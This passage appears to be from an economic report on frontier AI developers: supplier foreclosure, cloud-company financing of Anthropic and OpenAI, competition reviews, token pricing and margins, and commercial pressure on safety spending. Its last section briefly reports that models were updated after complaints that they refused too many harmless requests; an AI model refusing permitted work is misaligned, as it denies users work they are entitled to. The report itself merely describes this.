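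The supplier in the model chooses the price of access and the quality of service for itself and for its rivals. Quality here means things like speed, reliability and the amount of text a model can handle at once. The application companies then decide whether to enter the market and how much effort to put into their products, and customers choose among the results. The supplier gives its rivals worse service than its own application gets when:

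α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the supplier's gain from attracting customers to its own application. It rises with α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model, and with m, the supplier's profit margin on its application. S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share.

The right side is the income the supplier loses when bad service drives rivals away. It depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival is active in the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to quality (η), and the quality the rival receives (q). If rivals can easily move to another supplier, η is high and discriminating against them is unprofitable.

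Besanson estimates that the quality gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic's figure is low because about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses and outside developers, and it would lose some of that revenue by giving them worse service. Besanson considers the risk higher in coding tools, but found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code.

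Besanson acknowledges that these estimates are illustrations, and the published formula doesn't seem to produce them. The paper sets the remaining cost factor at 1, so the gap should equal the left side of the formula minus the right. With the paper's inputs for Google (α of 0.8, m of 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side can't exceed about 0.08 whatever the market shares, yet the reported gap is 0.27. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what affects a supplier's motive than for ranking companies.

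The model also includes suppliers that are generous at first and let service get worse once customers would find it costly to leave. A supplier can also disadvantage rivals by keeping its best model from them. Anthropic, for example, limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners in April 2026. Besanson notes that limiting access can benefit the public if the model is dangerous, so it isn't in itself evidence of foreclosure.

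Much of this reasoning also applies to compute, but foreclosure is harder there for two reasons. The model assumes a single supplier, whereas Anthropic buys compute from many. A developer that rents whole data centres can also measure how many chips it gets and how fast they run, while an application company may never learn that a rival's requests are processed first.

Anthropic was unhappy with how slowly engineers added Claude's new features to Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells AI models, according to 張. Amazon's engineers complained that they couldn't customise Claude deeply enough. Since both sides were frustrated, the dispute looks more like ordinary friction between partners than a plan to hold Claude back.

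### How suppliers finance their customers

Supplier financing is investment, credit or guarantees that a developer receives from a company that sells it chips or compute. Anthropic receives all three. Its suppliers' money helps it grow, and much of it comes with conditions that keep Anthropic buying from them.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, according to Zinner. It also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more before the end of 2030, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. Anthropic says it has exceeded such revenue targets before. But if Anthropic misses one, Google can delay the money tied to these targets when Anthropic would be most likely to need it.

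Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares under an agreement signed in April. It will provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, each tied to a capacity milestone in its commercial agreements with Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore draw more of this money as it takes more capacity from Amazon.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. These loans were meant to turn into shares, but converting them would have taken Amazon's stake above a 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

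Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's minimum commitment has since grown to $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That is about nine times Microsoft's maximum investment.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips to Anthropic, offers credit instead of buying shares. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent with promissory notes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Each note replaces a rent payment, so Broadcom hands over no cash, and Anthropic owes the money later with interest.

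The notes are useful if Anthropic's revenue arrives more slowly than its bills, but they are expensive. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over five years, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.9 billion at 13%. Broadcom doesn't sell a rival to Claude, so it has less reason than Google to want Anthropic to fail.

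In 2025, OpenAI depended mainly on one supplier, Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. Cape Fear Advisors report that Microsoft received about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs, or roughly $17 billion. This included about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, so it paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

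OpenAI has since spread its purchases more widely. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI. About a third of that is with Microsoft and about 40% is with Oracle, which doesn't sell a frontier model. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which accounts for $250 billion of the roughly $300 billion of AI compute contracts that AIStockWire attributes to Microsoft. If Microsoft drove OpenAI out of business, it would lose most of those sales.

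### What a supplier gains and loses by owning a stake

A supplier that owns a stake in a developer has less reason to harm it. In the invented example, refusing to supply the developer gained the supplier $800 million a year if it could rent the chips to others. The developer lost $15 billion a year in sales, or $9 billion in profit at the same 60% margin. If the supplier owned 14% of the developer, its share of that lost profit would be $1.26 billion, leaving it $460 million a year worse off. A stake of about 9% would be enough to cancel the supplier's gain.

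The supplier's stake protects the developer best if most of its lost customers would go to a third company. If they switched to the supplier instead, the supplier would keep all the profit from them but, as a 14% owner, bear only 14% of the developer's loss.

Amazon and Google would lose a lot of money if Anthropic's value fell. Google's 14% stake was worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by the first quarter of 2026, and reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its holdings in that quarter alone.

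These stakes give the investors few formal powers. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". After the share sale, its founders would control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. Zinner reports that Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit.

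A supplier can still have influence without votes. Google and Amazon together can provide up to $35 billion more if the conditions are met, so Anthropic might hesitate to do something that either company would strongly dislike, even if no contract forbids it. Anthropic doesn't urgently need this money while other investors are eager to invest, so the influence would matter most in a downturn.

A supplier also learns about its customer. A developer has to order capacity long before using it, so its orders may reveal how large a model it plans to train or how fast it expects sales to grow. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its filing that what Amazon, Google and Microsoft learn this way "could inform their competitive strategies", and that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

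These warnings are weak evidence that any of this has happened. Companies list risks in a share-sale filing partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they include many that never occur. Anthropic also describes the same partnerships in the filing as an advantage, because the cloud companies' sales networks let it reach far more customers than it could alone. Both descriptions can be true, because a partner that brings in nearly half of a developer's revenue is very valuable and very hard to do without.

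### Whether the financing is circular

Critics call these arrangements circular because the supplier invests in a developer, which spends the money on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports higher sales, investors take this as proof of strong demand for AI, and the developer's value rises. The supplier also reports a profit on its stake. In the worst case, the same few billion dollars could make both companies look successful without any customer paying for AI.

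The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns of a different problem, that the financing ties companies and lenders together so closely that trouble in one place is more likely to spread to others. Even if every customer is real, a sharp fall in Anthropic's revenue, for example, could reduce Google's cloud sales and the value of its Anthropic shares, and leave it paying data-centre debt that it has agreed to support.

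The amounts are large enough to matter outside the technology industry. The Bank of England put the largest cloud companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it is far more than the companies would lose in any likely downturn. The Bank also expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bond borrowing by financially strong companies (Morningstar, 2026, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*).

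Anthropic's filings support the complaint that the financing is opaque. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its partners told the US securities regulator that year. It found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, but both sides named only four of them. For example, Anthropic has promised the cloud company Akamai about $11.6 billion, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same set of loans also differ by $15.7 billion.

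The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that customers want what the chips produce. GPU rental prices rose in 2026, and Anthropic had to limit paying customers' use of Claude, neither of which would happen if suppliers were inventing the demand.

One test of the criticism is whether a developer could have paid for its compute without its suppliers' money. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The $15 billion that Google and Amazon invested in it that spring would have covered this, but so would its revenue of $16.3 billion. Nearly half of that revenue came through the cloud companies, though most of that share presumably came from businesses that chose to buy Claude from them.

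OpenAI looks more dependent on investors. Its revenue in 2025 covered less than 40% of its costs, so investors paid for much of what it bought from Microsoft. Little of that revenue came from investors, though. Microsoft paid it $303 million and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, paid $867 million, together about 9% of the total.

So the claim that demand is fake looks wrong, at least for these two companies. The Bank's concern is harder to answer, because strong demand in 2026 does not guarantee that developers can make payments due in the 2030s.

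### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, rights to part of their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to sell a model exclusively. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

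The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for the developers to switch suppliers. They also thought the cloud companies could learn sensitive technical and business information unavailable to their competitors. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners objected to part of the report. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chairman a few days later.

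The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined five partnerships under its merger rules, which can apply when one company gains "material influence" over another, even without buying it:

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer | May 2024: merger rules don't apply | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection, whose key staff it hired | September 2024: cleared | Inflection wasn't a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter |
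| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: merger rules don't apply | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: merger rules don't apply | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: merger rules don't apply | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, but had not gone on to gain control |

These decisions were mostly about whether the authority had the power to act. It went on to decide whether the deal would harm competition only in the Inflection case, so the other four provide little evidence on whether a cloud company could shut out a developer. The European Commission likewise concluded in 2024 that EU merger rules didn't apply to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI because Microsoft hadn't gained lasting control, though the Commission continued to look at whether exclusive terms in their agreement might harm competitors.

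Merger rules cover investments, but a refusal to sell falls under other laws, which give a developer limited protection. American courts generally let even a dominant company choose its customers, with a narrow exception when it gives up a profitable relationship to drive out a rival. In the EU, a dominant company usually has to supply a competitor only if its product is indispensable to that competitor. A developer that buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX at the same time would find it hard to prove that any one of them is indispensable. Adding suppliers makes an attempt to shut Anthropic out less likely to succeed, but it weakens Anthropic's legal case if a supplier tries.

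Authorities have also examined the cloud companies' wider power. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses in late 2024. In July 2025, a UK inquiry found that competition in cloud services wasn't working well and recommended that the country's competition authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' cloud businesses should face the extra duties that EU law places on the largest digital platforms. It aimed to finish in about a year. Such rules could make it easier for customers to switch clouds, but they wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

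Despite the partnership inquiries, Google and Amazon both signed new financing agreements with Anthropic in 2026. Sing Tao Daily reported in October that these relationships had drawn the attention of competition authorities. Anthropic would almost certainly now be large enough for the UK's merger rules, which since January 2025 have generally covered companies with more than £100 million of UK revenue. Its annualized revenue is about $65 billion, so it would pass that test if even 1% of its sales were in the UK. To review a new investment by Amazon, the UK authority would still have to find that Amazon had gained material influence, and non-voting shares and a 12% limit make that harder to show.

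## How model prices pay for the next model

Anthropic had raised about $141 billion from investors by the end of June 2026, according to Parekh, and has promised its suppliers several times as much. Customers will have to pay most of the difference. They already pay far more than it costs to run Claude, but Anthropic spends most of the surplus on developing new models.

### Price, serving margin and operating profit

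Developers usually price models per million tokens, with one rate for input (the text a model reads) and a higher rate for output (the text it writes). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Sacra. A customer who sends it 100,000 tokens of documents and gets back a 5,000-token report pays 40 cents for the input and 10 cents for the output.

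The serving margin is the revenue from a model minus the cost of running it for customers, before any spending on new models. If that report cost Anthropic 8 cents to produce, the serving margin would be 42 cents, or 84% of the price. Operating profit is what remains after all the costs of running the business, including staff, research and training.

A developer can have a high serving margin and still make an operating loss if it spends more on each new model than it earns from the previous one. Suppose it trains a model for $1 billion and earns a serving margin of $3 billion on it the next year. The model has earned three times its training cost, but if the developer spends $4 billion that year on a successor, it reports a loss of $1 billion. If the successor then earns $12 billion while the developer spends $16 billion on a third model, the loss grows to $4 billion, although the first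 two models were good investments. Whether the third is also a good investment depends on its future sales.

Anthropic would find it hard to stop training and rely on revenue from its existing models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That figure probably overstates how much revenue it would lose by stopping, since many customers who moved to a newer Claude would have kept using the old one if Anthropic hadn't released a new one. They would be more likely to leave once a competitor had a better model.

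### How customers pay

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from usage-based fees in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. These fees rise with the computing a customer uses, so heavy users are profitable. Spending can grow quickly when customers use agents, which call the model many times while they read files, edit them and test the results. Anthropic charges less for input it has already processed and for work that can wait until chips are free.

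Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans cost $100 or $200. Because the price is fixed, the developer makes money on light users and may lose money on people who use the service all day. Usage limits cap that loss, and tightening them raises the effective price without changing the advertised one. In March 2026, when Anthropic was short of compute, users of its coding tool complained that allowances for a five-hour session ran out in under 90 minutes, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* in the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha.

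Large companies often pay a monthly fee for each employee plus usage charges. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering them lower token prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts give Anthropic revenue it can count on when it orders chips.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Two published figures for Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 conflict. Kahn reports $9.7 billion for R&D compute alone, but EconoTimes reports $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure, including what Anthropic used to serve customers. The $9.7 billion is most likely the company's total R&D expense, which would include researchers' pay. That fits Anthropic's operating costs of about $17 billion, which would leave $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else after $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for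 R&D.

R&D compute therefore probably cost about $6.5 billion, which is the $8.945 billion minus the $2.4 billion spent on serving. Downing similarly estimates that less than a third of the compute bill went on serving customers. R&D compute could have cost a little more, because some of the $2.4 billion may have paid for things other than compute, or less, if Anthropic records the cost of serving free users elsewhere.

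Anthropic's serving margin was about $13.9 billion, or 85%, on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose by 135% from a year earlier while revenue grew fourteenfold, which implies that serving costs fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run its models, kept its chips busier or sold more of its expensive models, but the totals don't separate these causes.

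A Chinese news report put Anthropic's gross margin at about 65% around September, well below 85%. The figure may be lower because it counts the cloud companies' share of sales as a cost, or because Anthropic rented expensive compute over the summer.

Other developers also earn more from customers than they spend on serving them. This table gives costs per dollar of revenue. The rows for 2025 use Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, in which Anthropic's figures come from its own projections late in the year:

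| Developer and period | Serving customers | R&D compute | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.15 | about $0.40 | $0.49 | $1.04 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.60 | $0.91 | $0.64 | $2.16 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $0.72 | $2.68 | $2.53 | $5.92 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $0.33 | $6.78 | $4.44 | $11.56 |

Z.ai kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, a better margin than Anthropic's that year. It still had by far the largest loss for its size, because it spent $183 million on R&D compute and had only $27 million of revenue.

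Anthropic's much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year is a poor measure of whether its prices cover its costs. Parekh explains that about $72.4 billion of it came from notes that investors can convert into shares. Those notes gained value as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

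Compute took a shrinking share of Anthropic's revenue until the summer of 2026:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $1.47 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
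| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

These figures come from Parekh, Sacra and Tully, some by subtraction. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was about $7.4 billion by these figures, compared with the $6.8 billion Epoch AI had estimated from the projections.

Anthropic's compute spending rose by 32 cents for each dollar of revenue it added in the second quarter of 2026, and by 80 cents in the third. Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter mainly on short-term compute and donation charges. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If the $5 billion of short-term compute that Rijo reports cost 13% more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, that premium alone would account for the loss. Anthropic hasn't published the premium.

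### What a 30% price cut would do

If Anthropic had charged 30% less in the first half of 2026 and customers had used Claude just as much, revenue would have fallen by $4.9 billion and the cost of serving them would have stayed the same. The serving margin would have fallen by the full $4.9 billion, or 35%. To restore it, customers would have had to use 54% more:

| | Actual | 30% cut, same use | 30% cut, 54% more use |
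|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $11.4 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Cost of serving | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Serving margin | $13.9 billion | $9.0 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Margin as a share of revenue | 85% | 79% | 79% |

To earn the same total margin after the price cut, a company would have to sell 1.54 times as much, because its margin on what it used to sell for $1 falls from 85.3 cents to 55.3 cents (85.3 ÷ 55.3 = 1.54). The percentage margin falls only from 85% to 79%, so a company whose sales volume didn't grow could report a healthy margin and still have a third less money for developing its next model.

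Cheaper serving alone can't make up for the price cut. Even if running Claude had cost nothing, Anthropic would have had $11.4 billion left instead of $13.9 billion, and would still have needed 22% more use to close the gap.

The same cut would hurt a developer with a thinner margin much more. If Anthropic's margin is 65%, use would have to rise by 86% to make up for it. DeepSeek's gross margin was about 45% in July 2026, so it would have to triple its sales volume. Z.ai's was about 26% in the first half of the year, so it would lose money on every token, however much it sold. In a price war between equally good models, the developer with the highest serving margin could hold out longest.

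Anthropic's actual price cuts have reduced its revenue by far less than 30%. Sacra reports that the company estimated the cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3% of what third-quarter revenue would have been without the cuts, assuming customers would have used as many tokens at the old prices. Revenue still rose by 47%.

### Serving customers or training the next model

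A price cut pays for itself only if the developer has enough chips to serve the extra demand. In the example, 54% more use would require about $1.3 billion of additional compute over six months. If Anthropic moved chips from development to serving, it would lose about a fifth of its R&D compute. It could rent more instead, but it would pay a higher price at short notice. If the additional compute cost twice as much as the rest, use would have to rise by 74% rather than 54% to restore the serving margin.

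If neither option is available, customers can't use more tokens at the lower price, and the developer loses 30% of its revenue. A developer with more demand than it can serve is better off raising prices or rationing use. A price cut makes more sense when new chips or a more efficient model free up capacity, or when customers are about to leave for a competitor.

When a developer releases the best model, users rush to it, and the developer has to limit their use, charge more or take computing power away from training. UncoverAlpha calls this the "Inference Trap". OpenAI took computing power from its researchers in March 2025, when a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million users in one hour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company also had to slow the release of new features.

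22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, roughly estimates how Anthropic's revenue depends on how it divides its chips between serving customers and R&D. It assumes that Anthropic has an average of 2 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, keeps it 60% busy, uses half of the busy capacity to serve customers and earns an average of $1.75 per million tokens. Annual revenue would then be $45 billion. On the same assumptions, using 60% of the busy capacity to serve customers would add $9 billion, if there were enough demand, but would leave a fifth less capacity for R&D.

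In the firm's second scenario, 7 gigawatts of capacity and an average price of $1 would bring in more than $200 billion a year. That revenue depends heavily on better chips, because each gigawatt would have to produce more than twice as many tokens as in the first scenario. With the first scenario's output per gigawatt, revenue would be only about $90 billion.

Anthropic has been pressing its partners to open data centres sooner, so it evidently expects to find customers for more capacity. In *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Vaughan attributes this push to the very high profits Anthropic could make on each server that runs its products. Training pays off only later, so a developer that looked only at this quarter's profit would train too little and might have nothing competitive to sell in a year.

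### Current prices and how they change

Anthropic's most expensive generally available model costs five times as much per token as its mid-range one, and dozens of times as much as a leading Chinese open-weight model:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | | about $0.87 |

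Token prices are only a rough guide to the cost of a job. One model may need several times as many tokens as another, or fail and have to start again. Most customers also pay much less per token, on average, than the output price. 22V Research's $1.75 average is far below even Sonnet's output price, presumably because agents read much more than they write, and much of what they read is repeated input billed at a discount.

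OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively to win over software developers. According to Sacra, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed in mid-August 2026, and Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. For individual subscribers, Claude Pro costs the same as ChatGPT Plus.

A customer can use a cheap Chinese open-weight model without sending data to China. The American company Fireworks, for example, runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and doesn't keep customers' data. The coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on top of Kimi K2.5. Cursor can now use Composer for some work that it might otherwise have paid Anthropic for.

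The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that using a model that matched GPT-3.5's score on a widely used test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024. Better chips, smaller models and competition contributed to the drop.

Prices for the newest models haven't fallen nearly as fast. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023, and Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5.1. Prices within a product line can be misleading. The output price of Anthropic's Opus models fell from $75 in 2024 to $20 for Opus 5.5, but in the meantime Anthropic introduced a more capable and more expensive class of model above them. UncoverAlpha reports that the first of these, Mythos Preview, cost about five times as much as the Opus model of the time.

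A customer whose needs stay the same can therefore expect to pay less each year, but one who always wants the best model can't. This means a developer earns most of a model's money in the months before others match it. A follower that arrives seven months later may have spent much less on R&D, but competition will already have lowered the price it can charge for that level of ability.

### Whether prices are subsidised or predatory

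A price is subsidised if someone other than the customer pays part of the cost. It is predatory if a company sets it below cost to drive out competitors, expecting to raise it once they have gone. A new company that loses money while it builds a customer base is subsidising its prices, but those prices aren't necessarily predatory.

Whether a price is below cost depends on which costs count. The lowest threshold includes only the cost of serving the customer, while a higher one adds a share of R&D and all other expenses. In the United States, a company that accuses a rival of predatory pricing has to show that the rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of the rival's costs, and that the rival had a good chance of recovering the losses later. US courts often use a measure close to the cost of serving. In the EU, a dominant company's prices are presumed illegal if they are below its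 average variable cost, which is roughly the same threshold. Prices between that and its average total cost are illegal if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

Anthropic's prices as a whole are far above the lower threshold. In the first half of 2026, it could have charged 80% less and still covered the cost of serving its customers. Customers paid about 96% of its total operating costs, and investors covered the remaining 4%. If the R&D in that total pays for models that will earn money later, investors may not have subsidized customers at all.

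The more common complaint is about subscriptions. UncoverAlpha argued in spring 2026 that developers were still subsidising many of them, and gave the example of a $20 plan that costs more than $100 to serve. Some heavy users may well cost that much. But subscribers as a group paid Anthropic about $3.2 billion in the first half of the year, more than the $2.4 billion it spent on serving all its customers, including those who paid by usage. If the $2.4 billion covers everything Anthropic spent on serving subscribers, it can't have been losing money on them as a group.

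The third quarter is less clear. Subscriptions brought in about $3.7 billion, while Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, much of it from SpaceX and intended mainly for subscribers. If more than about three-quarters of that compute went to subscribers, they cost more to serve than they paid. But Anthropic can move work between chips, so assigning the most expensive chips to one group of customers is somewhat arbitrary.

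Anthropic cut prices before its share sale, although UncoverAlpha had also predicted that prices for frontier models would inevitably rise as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public. The newsletter had assumed that both companies kept about 40% of revenue after the cost of serving customers, which was about right for Anthropic in 2025 but far too low for 2026.

OpenAI's finances for 2025 are better evidence of subsidy. According to the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors describe, customers paid only 38 cents of each dollar OpenAI spent. Even so, customers seem to have covered the cost of running the models, while investors mostly paid for research and growth. If about half of OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending went on inference, the company had nearly 40% of its revenue left after inference costs, even with a very large number of free users.

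A company with other profitable businesses, such as Google, Meta, Alibaba or ByteDance, could use those profits to keep model prices below cost for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic could. Outsiders would struggle to prove this cross-subsidy, because none of these four companies publishes the profit or loss on its models alone. It would be even harder to prove for Google, whose chip costs are low enough that a price that would lose money for a developer renting Nvidia chips may be profitable for Google.

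Predatory pricing would be difficult to profit from in this market because customers could switch to open-weight models once a company raised its prices. These models stay available even if their developer goes out of business. But they wouldn't protect customers who need the newest abilities. If low prices drove out all but one or two frontier developers, those remaining could charge more during the months when no one else had an equivalent model.

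The legal tests for predatory pricing also suit this industry poorly. Because serving is a small part of the cost, a leading developer could charge far too little for any newcomer to recover its R&D spending and still stay well above the threshold that American courts often use. So far, the leaders have mostly behaved like companies with more customers than they can serve. Anthropic spent much of 2026 limiting how much people could use Claude, whereas a company trying to drive out its competitors would want to serve everyone it could.

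### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic owes about $69.8 billion on its compute commitments in the year to September 2027, while customers had contracts to buy $13.8 billion of its services, according to Sacra. Even if all of those sales fell within the year, they would cover about a fifth of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers who are not obliged to keep buying.

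Whether Anthropic can pay depends mainly on how fast its revenue grows. Its costs other than compute and the donation charges came to about 33 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. If that ratio holds and Anthropic records all $69.8 billion as an expense within the year, it needs roughly $105 billion of revenue to break even. That is 31% more than the $80 billion annualized revenue that Sacra estimates for the end of October. Its revenue grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. But the company expects growth to slow, and according to You, its compute spending has recently been increasing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

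Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10%.

Customers can also move quickly when a rival's model is better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to users' dislike of several Opus models and a strong new model from OpenAI. He also mentions claims that usage falls over the summer, so the quarter is only modest evidence that customers switched. The legal software company Spellbook had a different reason to switch. It moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

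If customers did leave, Anthropic would lose almost as much profit as revenue. A 15% fall in revenue would erase its adjusted margin for the third quarter if its costs stayed the same. The serving cost in the price-cut example would normally fall when customers used less, but under a take-or-pay contract Anthropic would still owe the money.

Fixed bills could also start a price war. A developer that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them saves very little by leaving them idle, so it gains from selling tokens at almost any price. If several developers had spare capacity at once, each would have reason to undercut the others. A developer could instead use its spare chips to train its next model, but that wouldn't bring in any money to pay the supplier that month. Anthropic could afford to do this for a while, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term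 investments and available credit, about twice what it owed on its commitments over the following year.

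## How commercial pressure affects spending on safety

Chips used to test whether a model is dangerous could instead be used to serve customers or train the next model. Safety work also takes time, and if a developer spends three extra months on it, a competitor may release an equally good model first. Commercial pressure can therefore reduce safety work even at a company with plenty of money.

Safety investment is the money, compute or staff time a developer spends, or the delay it accepts, to lower the risk of harm from its models. The safety tax is the performance, speed or revenue it gives up by making them safer. For example, a developer will lose some customers if its model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models partly in response to complaints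 that they refused too many requests.

### Which safety work pays for itself

Some safety work also makes a product easier to sell. Customers want a coding agent that doesn't delete their files, and a bank won't use a model that leaks its records. Developers pay for this kind of reliability and security, as they pay for speed, to attract customers.

Other safety work mostly protects people who aren't customers. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon does nothing for a company that uses the model to write advertisements. Some work benefits both the developer and the public. For example, guarding a model against theft stops competitors from copying it and keeps it away from criminals.

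A developer that cares only about profit will spend too little on protecting outsiders, because it pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a set of tests costs $100 million and would prevent an expected $30 million in lost sales and lawsuits for the developer and $200 million in harm to everyone else. The tests are clearly worth doing overall, but the developer would lose $70 million by running them. If courts made it pay for half of the harm to others, the tests would save it $130 million and it would run them. If running them also delayed a release and cost $50 million in sales, it would again decide against them.

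### What pushes developers to spend more

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that customers, liability law and regulation give companies in most industries reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons are weaker for AI companies.

Customers can reward a safer product only if they can recognise one. Few can judge the safety of a complex AI model before they use it. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor method when a single failure could be catastrophic.

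Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. If a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion one. Courts also need to trace the harm to a particular company. Current lawsuits mostly involve identifiable victims. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, and that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. These cases give developers a reason to protect their users, but less reason to prevent a disaster that might never lead to a successful lawsuit.

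Regulators lack the same information as customers, and a developer may be able to move to a country with looser rules. But governments had some effect in 2026. OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of ratings by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, notes that five American developers published or expanded their safety policies as US and EU legal deadlines approached.

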